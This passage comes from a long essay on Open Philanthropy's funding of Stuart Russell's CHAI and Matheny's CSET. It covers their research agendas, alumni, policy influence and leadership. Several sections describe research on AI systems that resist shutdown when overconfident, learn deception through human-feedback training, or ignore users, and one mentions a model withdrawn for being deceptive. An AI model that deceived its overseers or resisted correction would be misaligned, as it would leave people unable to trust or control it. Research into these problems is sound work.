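Open Philanthropy's later grants suggest that it was satisfied with the center's reputation. It added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs in November 2019, according to a later grant notice. In 2021 it renewed its support for another five years, and it lists the renewal at $11,955,246 after a change to the amount in April 2024. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the original rate and enough to meet the forecast's spending condition without any other donor. But the renewal doesn't show what the center was spending in August 2018, so it can't settle the forecast. The outcome of a single 50% forecast would also reveal little about the funder's judgement unless it was checked along with many others.

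The renewal was still only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had said he could eventually use.

### How the director's ideas became the agenda

Every possible research topic Open Philanthropy listed for the center concerned what people value and how a machine could learn it. The topics included learning values from text and video, handling vague terms such as "health", and weighing one person's interests against another's. This focus reflected Russell's own view of the problem. Other researchers might have started by making AI systems harder to fool or by studying what happens inside them.

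Russell thinks the field of AI is built on a mistake. In what he calls the standard model, a designer gives the machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works in a laboratory, where the machine can't do much, but it becomes dangerous when the machine is powerful and the objective is slightly wrong, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched turn to gold. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes a replacement with three principles. The machine's only objective is to help people get the future they prefer, it is uncertain what that future is, and it treats people's behavior as evidence of what they prefer.

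The technical starting point is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward, which is a score for good results, and the machine works out how to behave. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behavior and infers the reward that would explain it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A woman asks a software assistant to free up space on her computer, and it finds a folder of old photographs. Deleting the folder is worth 10 to her if she doesn't care about the photographs and -20 if she does. The assistant starts out 75% confident that she doesn't care. Then she opens another album from the same year. Suppose that people who treasure such photographs do this 60% of the time and other people do it 20%. The assistant's confidence drops to 50%, because 75% of 20% and 25% of 60% are both 15%.

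It now has three options. Deleting the folder is worth −5 on average, which is half of 10 minus half of 20. Leaving it alone is worth 0. Asking her is worth 5, because she will say yes in the half of cases where deletion is worth 10 and no in the other half. An assistant whose only goal is to satisfy her preferences will therefore ask and accept a no, while one with a fixed instruction to free up as much space as possible would have no reason to ask.

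The example is a simple assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's goal but only the person knows what it is. Russell, Dragan and two Berkeley colleagues, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Pieter Abbeel, set out the idea in a 2016 paper and called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, used that paper to illustrate what the center would do, and quoted Russell as saying that earlier work had led to "some surprising new ideas". The main advance over a machine that learns only by watching is that the person can teach it on purpose. The woman could move one photograph to a folder marked "keep" because she knows the assistant will draw the right conclusion.

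In 2017 the same four researchers applied the idea to the off switch. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them turn it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it was about to do something bad. But the reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more confident. If the assistant is 99% sure that the woman doesn't care about her photographs, asking is worth 9.9 and deleting is worth 9.7, so it does better to delete them without asking if interrupting her loses more than 0.2. If she also gives the wrong answer one time in ten, asking is worth only about 8.9, and the assistant does better to delete them without asking even if interrupting her loses nothing.

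That is fine if the assistant is right to be 99% sure. But if it started from bad assumptions, it will confidently delete photographs that she loves. Russell and the center's staff admitted this in 2020, writing that a machine with wrong starting beliefs could still resist shutdown and that the paper had only "taken a bite out of" the problem. They also concluded from a companion paper on obedience that commercial pressure for efficiency will tend to produce machines that sometimes ignore their users, because a machine performs best when it is neither perfectly obedient nor perfectly stubborn.

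Under this theory, designers no longer have to write down the right objective, but they still have to give the machine the right kind of uncertainty about that objective. The early version also assumed that people's preferences stay the same. A machine built on that assumption might freely change what people want, perhaps to something easier to provide. Most of the early results were about one person and one machine, but any real system would have to serve many people who disagree. Russell taught a course on that problem in 2020 with two philosophers and an economist.

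These problems suit a university, though a company with a product to release would probably have chosen different ones. They are precise enough for a doctoral thesis, they connect AI to economics and philosophy, and nobody expects to solve them quickly.

### Running a center from a professor's chair

Russell began with seven co-investigators and collaborators. Abbeel, Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. All of them already had jobs and research programs. A professor can build a center quickly this way because it needs no new faculty posts, but the director then can't tell most of the senior people what to work on.

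By September 2020 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of 5. It didn't require all of them to follow the director's theory, and some of their work was not mainly about assistance games. Adam Gleave, a doctoral student, led work showing that an opponent could defeat apparently strong game-playing systems by behaving in strange ways. Andrew Critch, a research scientist at the center, and David Krueger wrote a long survey of how AI could threaten human survival, with particular attention to unplanned interactions among many AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, another doctoral student, led the paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced a test of language models that became one of the best known in AI.

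The looseness makes the center's output hard to measure. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) counted 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. In the following year's *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted 32 by student researchers. But the center's publication lists also include Halpern's work on how networked computers choose a leader and a research fellow's paper on diagnosing hepatitis B. Some of this research would surely have happened without CHAI, and the totals don't show how much.

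Russell wanted the new approach to become normal in mainstream AI, so the center sent most of its papers to the most selective general conferences instead of writing mainly for people who already worried about AI risk. He also rewrote his textbook for a fourth edition, published in 2020, which explains the dangers of the standard model and covers most of the center's technical work up to then. Almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used the book at the time. Few other directors could have reached so many students with their center's ideas, and the funder didn't have to pay extra for it.

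CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, took on day-to-day management. He has a doctorate in computer vision from Harvard and, according to CHAI's *Our People*, founded a company that made technology for people with poor eyesight, which Amazon later bought. He also handles strategic outreach for the larger Berkeley AI Research Lab, which includes CHAI. Russell's own assistant works at CHAI but is on the payroll of an outside nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The university gave the center a permanent home, students and credibility, but evidently not everything its director needed.

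The annual workshop is one of the clearest signs of growth. It had 30 participants in 2017, 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it moved online. More than 200 came in 2023. A little over half of those at the 2020 workshop reported making significant changes to their work because of it, though people who have just attended a workshop may overestimate its effect.

Government money came much more slowly. CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022, six years after the center's launch, with 51 attendees and support from the National Science Foundation. The center still relied mainly on gifts at that point.

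### Where the students went

If the funder mainly wanted more capable people working on AI safety, the students are better evidence than the papers. CHAI has at least 18 former doctoral students. It lists 15 as alumni and Scott Emmons as an affiliate, and its 2023 progress report includes Paria Rashidinejad and Andrea Bajcsy among the graduates.

Seven of the 18 went to companies. Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Emmons joined Google DeepMind, Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins joined OpenAI, and the other two went to Meta and the self-driving car company Cruise. Five went to universities, including Hadfield-Menell to MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac to Princeton and Dorsa Sadigh to Stanford. The five also include Rashidinejad, who initially stayed at Berkeley as a postdoc. Another five work at AI safety nonprofits, including Gleave, who founded FAR AI, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety.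 The last runs a startup.

That is a strong list for a center that began with about $1.1 million a year from its main funder. At least ten of the 18 hold jobs that are clearly in or close to AI safety, though the count is rough because you can't always tell from a job title at a large company what someone works on. The list also shows that a center can train people who then start or lead other organizations, which Open Philanthropy didn't mention among its reasons for the grant.

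It is harder to say how many of these careers CHAI caused. Sadigh came from another professor's laboratory and finished in 2017, less than a year and a half after the center opened. Hadfield-Menell and Fisac had both started their doctorates in 2013, before it opened. Shah is a better example of what the funder hoped for. He was working on programming languages when he became convinced that AI safety mattered, and CHAI gave him a place to work on it when he joined in 2017, in his fourth year. He then started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of research that had more than 1,700 subscribers by 2020.

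Hadfield-Menell's faculty job at MIT may be the best sign that the subject had become respectable. Russell and his staff believed Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired after a job talk about these risks and the new model. Open Philanthropy had wanted this from an academic center, and a nonprofit without doctoral students would have found it much harder to achieve.

The center's reports are not entirely reliable as evidence. Russell wrote in 2022 that six students had recently completed doctorates and taken new posts, but one of the six, Karthika Mohan, had been a postdoc. The same report repeats the 2020 headcount word for word, although it also describes new arrivals. These look like ordinary mistakes by a small staff, but they show that nobody outside the center was checking the figures closely.

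CHAI's website lists about 20 current doctoral students, some of whom may have left. The most recent started in fall 2025. CHAI had roughly 25 in 2020, so its number of doctoral students seems to have stopped growing. A professor can supervise only a limited number of students, regardless of funding.

### Russell in public

Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019. He wrote it to explain the risks of AI to the general public and to convince AI researchers that safety belonged at the center of their subject. Open Philanthropy gave a publicity firm $17,000 to promote it, a tiny sum compared with its other grants. Judea Pearl, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wrote that the book had converted him to Russell's concerns. Pearl was the kind of senior colleague the center was trying to reach, though endorsements on book jackets are usually generous.

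In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, a series that began in 1948. He estimated the audience to be in the tens of millions. He also made a short film, *Slaughterbots*, about swarms of small armed drones, and has campaigned for years against weapons that choose their own targets. CHAI justified including this work by arguing that if governments can't restrict machines that decide to kill people, they will find it harder to restrict other kinds of AI.

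After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments wanted Russell's advice much more often. In March 2023 he attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street about the risks and opportunities of AI. Over three days in April he gave a keynote for the Dutch parliament, met a US congressman and talked to the staff of three senators. Later that month he testified to a House of Lords committee on autonomous weapons. He also signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

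Russell and his staff reported that his involvement had been "instrumental" in getting the European Union to treat recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, as high-risk under its AI Act. That claim dates from May 2023, a year before the EU adopted the law, so it can only refer to a draft. The report provides no outside evidence for the claim, and his busy calendar shows that officials wanted to hear from him but not what they did afterward.

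Russell therefore did much of a policy entrepreneur's work without giving up his professorship. His authority came from his research, and a tenured professor can criticize AI companies without worrying about his salary. But the policy work took a lot of time. He made hundreds of speaking and media appearances in a single year, according to the same report, while also advising students and running a second center at Berkeley, the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public.

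### The problem of language models

A more serious problem for CHAI's agenda than its director's schedule was that researchers designed much of it for machines with explicit objectives and probabilities, like the assistant with the photographs. The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are large language models, which companies first train to predict text. These models have no obvious place for a designer to insert the right uncertainty about what people want. Their goals, if they have any, are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret properly.

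Russell and his staff still had much to do in September 2020, when they published a plan to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and other branches of AI so that each could handle uncertain objectives. They accepted that the field wouldn't abandon the standard model until someone showed that the new one worked better in practice, and suggested trying it on recommender systems, personal assistants, robots, financial advisers and design tools. OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a large language model, a few months earlier. Companies soon built assistants that millions of people used, without waiting for the field to be rebuilt.

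Russell replies that this proves his point, because a company that trains a system without understanding how it works can't prove that it is safe. The center had an example in 2023, when Gleave, Russell and colleagues found a simple way to beat programs that play the board game Go far better than any human. No human player would have fallen for the winning strategy. If a superhuman system can have a flaw like that, good average performance is weak evidence that a system will behave well when it matters.

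This is a strong argument for worrying about language models but a weaker one for assistance games, because it shows that the popular method has serious faults without showing that a practical alternative exists. Being told that models should have been built differently doesn't much help someone who has to make next year's models safer.

Another reply is that part of Russell's idea did reach language models. Companies commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the company trains the language model to score well on those predictions. The machine's objective comes from human choices, as Russell wanted. But the usual version then treats the predicted score as a fixed target, which leaves out the uncertainty about the objective that was meant to make a machine accept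 correction. CHAI also doesn't deserve sole credit for the method, since other groups developed it too.

People at the center adapted faster than its official theory changed. Emmons studied how training on human feedback can lead to deception when an AI system has more information than the person judging it. Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team. Lawrence Chan went to METR, a nonprofit that tests what language models can do. Language model alignment was one of eight subjects at the 2023 annual workshop. An advantage of funding a professor who gives students freedom is that a student can change topics in a few months without asking the funder, and sometimes without agreeing with the director.

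More recent projects apply CHAI's earlier questions to newer systems. CHAI lists an intern, Dillon Sandhu, who is measuring how well language-model agents can hand over control when they are likely to fail. His project is close to the off-switch problem, but it tests existing systems instead of proving a theorem about ideal ones. Ben Plaut, a postdoc, studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs and looks for methods that have a theoretical basis but can also be tried on current models. Cassidy Laidlaw, a doctoral student, is looking for ways to solve assistance games at a larger scale. Nitzberg has supervised work on an AI policy tracker.

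### The center in 2026

CHAI scheduled its tenth annual workshop for June 4–7, 2026, at the Asilomar conference grounds on the California coast, and planned to invite about 250 people. *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) called for posters on topics many of which would have been familiar in 2016: language model safety, interpretability, assistance games, provably beneficial AI and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

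Russell's position had hardly changed. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell said, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), adds that he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014 because he thought it had led people to aim for machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He also wanted governments to certify AI models before release, as they do airliners.

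This consistency is a strength if Russell is right about the foundations, because the center will have spent ten years preparing an alternative that the field will eventually need. If safer versions of today's systems turn out to be good enough, the center's graduates will probably have mattered more than its theory. Open Philanthropy would have done reasonably well in either case, because Russell could attract good students even if parts of his theory failed.

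The center still depends heavily on Russell. He took his first degree in 1982, so it may need a successor before long. Nitzberg and an assistant director, Sarah Otis, could keep the center running for a while, but a new faculty director would have to supply ideas and attract donors. The newer professors on CHAI's faculty list include Emma Pierson, who works mainly on inequality and health care, and Serina Chang, who uses AI to study human behavior and public health. Either might take the center in quite a different direction. Hadfield-Menell's work is much closer to the original agenda, but he is at MIT.

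Russell now co-directs the Kavli Center with the bioethicist Jodi Halpern, according to the Kavli Foundation's *Bioethicist Jodi Halpern Joins Computer Scientist Stuart Russell as Co-Director*. A similar arrangement at CHAI would let donors and students get used to a second leader while Russell was still there, though the Kavli appointment isn't evidence that anyone plans one. The timing of a handover matters because a five-year grant made in 2021 runs out in about 2026. Without a renewal in place, a new director would have to raise several million dollars from Russell's donors while still getting to know them.

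## Jason Matheny and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Unlike CHAI, which has yet to replace its founding director, CSET had to replace Jason Matheny little more than two years after its founding grant, while Open Philanthropy was still by far its largest donor. In its account of the January 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy had written that it "would need to reconsider" its support if Matheny left. He left in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy gave the center another $38.92 million.

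The founding grant was $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year, about ten times what CHAI received. Open Philanthropy called it large compared with its other individual grants, partly because a new center needs a long commitment. CSET's grant was probably also larger than CHAI's because CSET had to hire most of its staff, while Russell's senior colleagues at Berkeley already had university salaries.

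The planning sessions took place in 2018, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Muehlhauser announced the grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* on February 28, 2019, the same day Georgetown did.

### Why Matheny

From 2015 to 2018 Matheny ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* lists earlier jobs at Oxford, Princeton, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity, and two biotechnology companies he co-founded. He spent many years in global health and contributed to a World Bank publication on which diseases poor countries should tackle first. He also co-founded New Harvest, a nonprofit that supports research on making meat without raising animals.

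Matheny had already worked on AI policy. He co-led the White House's 2016 plan for AI research and served on its AI committee in 2018, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created that year.

Open Philanthropy thought Matheny combined three qualities "to a unique degree": security officials respected him, he paid unusual attention to the risks of new technologies, and he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Security officials respect plenty of their former colleagues, and the other two qualities are fairly common among effective altruists, but few effective altruists had run an intelligence agency's research program.

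Open Philanthropy also supported global health and alternatives to animal farming, so it was partly recognizing someone who thought as it did. It was sensible to look for this in a director who would have a lot of freedom, since shared goals reduce the need for supervision. But a funder can also overrate a candidate who agrees with it.

The reference checks were a safeguard against that. Staff concluded from them that the relevant people considered Matheny well informed and credible. The conversations were "on background", meaning the funder would not name the people it spoke to. This probably made those people franker, but readers can't tell how many there were, whether Matheny suggested them, or whether any had doubts.

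The published findings also don't cover how well Matheny managed people. His record offered some evidence, because he had spent three years running an agency that chose and funded research. Open Philanthropy had much less evidence when it judged whether Russell could run a center.

### The founding team

Matheny had also recruited several colleagues by the time Open Philanthropy published its reasons, and Open Philanthropy described seven of them. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been a program manager at IARPA and deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from published material. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon, and Jamie Baker had been the chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Ben Buchanan,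 a Georgetown professor, had written a book on cybersecurity and international conflict. Tessa Baker, who had been a consultant to several government agencies, ran operations.

The seventh was Helen Toner, the director of strategy and plans. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI. She then studied Chinese AI in Beijing before joining CSET.

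Open Philanthropy disclosed that Toner had worked there but didn't discuss whether this had affected the decision, in keeping with its policy since 2017 of not writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees. CSET's staff also reviewed the write-up of the grant before publication. There is no sign that Toner's old job got CSET the money, and the case for the grant rests much more on Matheny. Still, outsiders would want to know who had recused themselves from the decision to award $55 million to a center with a former Open Philanthropy employee in a senior post.

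A few of Matheny's founding colleagues were professors, but the core of CSET, unlike that of CHAI, was a staff who worked for the director. The team also mattered because the funder had assessed its members as well as Matheny, so it would know the people who remained if he left.

### Four reservations

Open Philanthropy listed four risks, the first of which was that the grant might be too early. Nobody understood the benefits and dangers of advanced AI well in 2019, so even a very good think tank might have had little useful advice to give.

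Open Philanthropy also worried that officials might respond with premature, harmful regulation if CSET encouraged them to think about AI as a security matter. It believed that CSET shared its caution. Still, CSET could cause this harm by succeeding at influencing officials, and a conventional measure of a think tank's influence, such as the number of officials it briefs, would not detect the harm.

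The third risk was Matheny's departure. The funder acknowledged that his leadership contributed substantially to its case for funding CSET, and that without him it would have to reconsider its agreement with CSET's future plans and its support for them. The fourth risk was that new organizations run into unexpected trouble.

The warning about Matheny was unusually candid, but Open Philanthropy committed itself to very little. It didn't say who would reconsider the five-year grant, what a successor would have to be like, or what would happen to the unspent money.

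It was also in tension with one of CSET's main goals, preparing people for important jobs in policy. Matheny, the director, was the staff member best qualified for such a job. If he went into government, that would serve the center's goal, but the funder would lose much of its reason for supporting the center.

### The departure and the renewal

In January 2021, the month President Biden took office, Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million, mainly for work on security and AI. It still described Matheny as CSET's leader.

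Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021) reported that CSET announced Matheny's White House appointment on March 8, 2021. CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021), dated the next day, also reports him joining the administration. Neither gives his last day at Georgetown, so March 8 is the best available date for his departure, about 26 months after the founding grant.

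Matheny received three titles at once, covering technology and national security at the National Security Council and the White House science office. In a note to staff, Joel Hellman, the dean of Georgetown's foreign service school, praised him for building CSET into "a major player" in a few years, according to FedScoop. Murdick became CSET's interim director.

The $38.92 million followed in August, for three years of general support. That is about $13 million a year, a higher rate than the founding grant, and it came on top of what remained of that grant. In its one-paragraph notice, Open Philanthropy didn't name the new leader or say whether it had reconsidered anything, whereas the 2019 account set out the case and the risks at some length. Staff may have reviewed the center thoroughly in private, or worked with Murdick long enough to feel no need to.

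The answer was clearly yes, whatever the process was. By then CSET was calling Murdick its director rather than interim director, and it reported more than 50 full-time staff and 120 reports. In 2019 the funder had almost nothing to judge except Matheny and the people who had agreed to join him. Two and a half years later it could read CSET's reports and ask officials whether they used them. Key-person risk had fallen because CSET had built its own record while Matheny was there.

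His new job may even have made the center more valuable to its funder, which wanted well-informed policymakers, because the person who had designed CSET's research was now one of them.

In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Murdick called the first funding "basically a risk" and the new money a validation of the work. Grantees usually see renewals this way, but a funder can also renew a grant because stopping would waste what it has already built.

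CSET and the student newspaper both put the increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy does, and none of the three explains the difference. By Open Philanthropy's count, its three grants totaled $101.92 million. CSET expected its total funding to last through 2025.

Other donors gave far less. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation awarded $2 million over two years in November 2019 for a program on AI and cybersecurity, according to its *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program*. At $1 million a year, that was less than a tenth of what Open Philanthropy was providing. Murdick therefore inherited a center that Open Philanthropy could have closed by withdrawing its support, and its decision to keep funding the center mattered more than anything he could have raised elsewhere in those five months.

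### What a director from government built

CSET grew from two people in 2019 to 63 full-time staff in 2023, when it also had 37 Georgetown student interns, according to CSET (2023). Most of that growth came in the first two and a half years. By comparison, CHAI had five core staff after four years, though it also had many affiliated professors and students.

Matheny could hire quickly because CSET already had funding, and it came with few restrictions. Murdick said in 2021 that CSET's researchers could choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. He thought this made CSET unique among think tanks, but Birdsall had enjoyed much the same freedom at the Center for Global Development.

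Unusually for a Washington think tank, CSET employed data scientists, software engineers, survey specialists and translators alongside its policy analysts. About 12 of the 49 resident staff listed on its website in July 2026 worked in data, software or surveys.

CSET's translators gave other people a reason to come to the center, because much of the evidence about what Beijing intends is in documents that few American officials can read. By the end of 2023, CSET had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese, and published 192. The translations included China's 14th Five-Year Plan and its industrial strategy, "Made in China 2025".

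A 2025 study of the Chinese military shows how the two kinds of skill work together. Researchers gathered public notices of defense contracts and looked at which companies had won nearly 3,000 awards related to AI. They found newer commercial vendors supplying the military alongside traditional state-owned contractors. A follow-up series examines what the military was trying to buy. An intelligence agency might do similar work, but CSET can publish its results, and a member of Congress can read them without a security clearance.

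Matheny's background probably shows most clearly here. Hannas had done open-source analysis of Chinese technology for the CIA, and Murdick had worked on data at two government agencies, so they already knew what kind of product officials would use.

The center also presented its findings in forms that suited officials. In 2023 it gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times, mostly before Congress. It published more than 250 reports in its first five years, and staff presented some technical work at academic conferences. Unlike CHAI, whose main product was conference papers, the center never made journal articles its main product, because peer review can take a year and a congressional aide may need an answer within days.

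Some of CSET's totals are broader than their labels suggest. It reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" in 2023, but about half of these appear to have been media interviews and quotations. The 100 or more "data-rich analyses" it published that year included over 50 blog posts and commentaries. The center was clearly busy, but neither total measures its effect on officials' decisions.

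In August 2021 CSET also reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress, elsewhere in the government and at Stanford. Some current staff had fellowships in Congress or the executive branch. CSET didn't say how many people had moved, so the number can't be compared with CHAI's 18 former doctoral students. By then more than 70 Georgetown students had also worked as research assistants, and their later careers could prove as important as those of the early staff.

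A fast flow of people into government suits the funder's purpose, but an analyst who takes a White House job can no longer write CSET's next report, and the director has to keep recruiting just to keep the center the same size. CHAI loses students too, but doctoral students normally leave, and the program admits new ones every year.

### AI chips and export controls

CSET is best known in Washington for its work on chips. Training an advanced AI system takes large numbers of specialized chips, and only a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, make the best chips or the machines used to produce them. A government that controls exports of the chips or the machines can therefore slow a rival's progress in AI. The question for Matheny's center is how much its research influenced the U.S. government's decision to use export controls for this purpose.

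CSET's early research included *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, published about a year before shortages during the pandemic made chips front-page news, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In a later report, CSET researchers argued that the United States could use export and investment controls to exploit China's weakness in making chips, according to the center's summary. Saif Khan, a research fellow, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the importance of American leadership in chips and AI, according to CSET.

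On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. CSET then published two papers on whether existing law let the government stop Chinese users from renting the same chips through cloud computing companies abroad. A year later, CSET explained the administration's more complicated revision of the rules. In April 2024, according to CSET, two of its analysts sent formal comments on a proposed rule to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

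This evidence shows that CSET worked on the subject early, recommended something like the policy that followed, and had access to the people making it. In its 2023 report, CSET went further, claiming a "critical role" in informing the government's efforts and saying it had been the first to highlight the importance of advanced chips to AI research and American security. It also said that its research and contacts helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided billions of dollars for American chipmaking.

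CSET's claims are more modest in the details. On export controls, it said its work had helped inform thinking about chipmaking equipment in more than one administration. On the October 2022 decision to restrict the chips themselves, it said only that it had "pivoted" to the next question, about cloud computing. This reads like an honest account of a center that had done early work for one policy and then had to catch up when the government went further.

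The CHIPS Act is harder to credit to anyone in particular. Pandemic shortages had made chips an urgent political problem, and American chipmakers stood to gain from subsidies. CSET was one of many helpful contributors. Its maps of the supply chain plausibly made the law somewhat better informed, but Congress probably would have acted without them.

By August 2021, CSET could point to citations in reports by the White House, the National Security Commission on AI, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. These citations are weaker evidence of its usefulness than they look, because Matheny had served on the commission while directing CSET and had since gone to work at the White House. The citations from Congress are better evidence that people without a connection to him found the work useful.

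Matheny himself may have been the most important channel between CSET and the Biden White House. According to The Wire China, he was the "go-to guy" for making sure it understood how technology affected national security. He would have known CSET's chip research better than almost any other official. If the center's ideas reached the administration mainly through him, the $55 million bought influence partly by preparing CSET's director for office. But Matheny might well have gone to the White House from IARPA or another job and given much the same advice. Without an account from the officials who wrote the controls, there is no good way to separate the center's influence from his.

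Matheny had left the White House by the time the chip controls came out in October 2022. He became president of the RAND Corporation, a much larger research institute, on July 5 of that year, according to citybiz's *Jason Matheny Appointed CEO of RAND Corporation* (2022).

Not all of CSET's research favored controls. *AI and Compute*, published in January 2022, argued that growth in the computing power used to train AI was slowing. CSET later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that talented people were the main resource. If that is right, denying China chips should slow it less than supporters of controls expect. CSET presented these results as an alternative to the popular view that only computing power matters, although its own research had helped draw policymakers' attention to chips.

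### Did the center feed a rivalry with China?

The most serious criticism of this work follows from Open Philanthropy's own reasons for funding it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy thought American security officials were too focused on technological superiority. It relied on *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, who argues that superiority is not the same as security. A country with the best AI can still have accidents. It can also suffer what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and can't be found in any one part, as when European countries armed and mobilized their way into the First World War.

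The funder was especially worried about arms races and weapons that a government feels it must use first or lose. It believed that single-mindedly pursuing superiority could make these dangers much worse, and hoped that a well-advised government would take them seriously. CSET then became prominent partly by helping officials keep a lead over China. An official who believes the United States is in a race has a reason to skip safety tests, and each new restriction gives China a reason to hurry too. On this view, funding CSET increased the dangers that the funder hoped to reduce.

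Some of CSET's recent activities fit the criticism well. It called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". The main speaker at its fall conference on Chinese AI was John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. Hannas's team has warned about China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence. CSET also says its study of Chinese military contracts informed congressional scrutiny of American chip exports to China.

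Other CSET work fits that description poorly. Sam Bresnick's 2024 report *China's Military AI Roadblocks* described serious technical obstacles to Beijing's plans, which a center that only wanted to alarm people would be unlikely to publish. Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase proposed a way to define and classify harms caused by AI systems. CSET also has a research grant program, formerly run by Toner, that pays outside scientists to work on problems such as keeping general-purpose AI systems operating as intended. One grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, arranged a test in which the British government could examine one of Anthropic's AI models without the company having to reveal its secrets.

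CSET's defenders could add that officials listen to people who are useful to them. A think tank that talked only about accidents might never have been invited to brief anyone, whereas one that could explain Chinese chipmaking could also bring up accidents during a briefing. This is plausible, and close to what Open Philanthropy hoped for when it chose a director whom security officials trusted. The test is whether that trust changed anything about safety. The largest policies that CSET connects with its research are chip subsidies, export controls and limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which all concern competition. It has less to show for its work on accidents, though a policy that prevents an accident is also harder to notice.

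In an interview published by CSET, Toner said that the center has no "house view" and that its researchers can disagree even on the most controversial issues. This bears on the criticism, although she was answering a question about her predecessors and not replying to critics. She also said that one of the questions CSET was founded to answer was what responsible competition in AI would look like.

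That is a fair answer to the charge that the center produces propaganda, but not to the charge that it emphasizes some subjects over others. A center without an official opinion still decides which subjects to study, whom to invite and which findings to promote. If most of the demand in Washington is for research on China, a responsive center will produce a lot of it, whatever its researchers think.

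Open Philanthropy's renewal doesn't resolve the question either, because it came more than a year before the October 2022 export controls. The funder's worry in 2019 about premature government involvement applied mainly to regulation of AI. Export controls were a different kind of intervention, which many people concerned about AI risk supported because they thought slowing China down would leave more time for safety. Danzig was among CSET's smaller donors in 2025, which suggests that he, at least, doesn't think the center betrayed his argument.

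### Two successors from the founding team

Murdick led CSET for about four and a half years, twice as long as Matheny. The public record shows no sign of a sharp change of direction under him. He expanded the center's translations and public data tools, and testified to both houses of Congress in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject there. By 2024 the center, which had mainly addressed federal officials, was also reaching out to companies, philanthropists, and state and local policymakers.

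The most awkward episode of those years involved Toner, a staff member who also sat on OpenAI's board. The board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Press reports connected the dispute with a paper that she and two CSET colleagues had published in October, and Axios (2023) remarked on how unusual it was for a university research center to be in the middle of a Silicon Valley boardroom fight. Key-person risk usually refers to the risk that a leader will leave, but a well-connected staff member's outside roles can also draw a center into controversy.

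Toner's career at Georgetown continued afterward. Murdick stepped down in 2025, and she became interim executive director on September 2, according to CSET. Murdick stayed at the university, where he now works on how students can learn with AI, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*.

Toner kept the interim title longer than Murdick had. She still had it when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 22, 2026, according to CSET's *Helen Toner*. By July, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

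Open Philanthropy's 2019 list of founding staff included both successors. Matheny led the center for only about two years, but people he recruited have now led it for more than five. When a founder is likely to leave early, the first few senior hires may matter more than anything else, because they are the obvious successors. It also helped that Murdick and Toner had run large parts of the organization. Greenstein, at the budget center, took some years to learn to hire such people.

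A drawback of promoting insiders is that nobody from outside takes a fresh look at the center's assumptions. Toner had also worked at Open Philanthropy. She left long before she became director, and her years at CSET were probably the better qualification, but her appointment would not reassure a critic who thinks the funder and the center are too close.

### CSET in 2026

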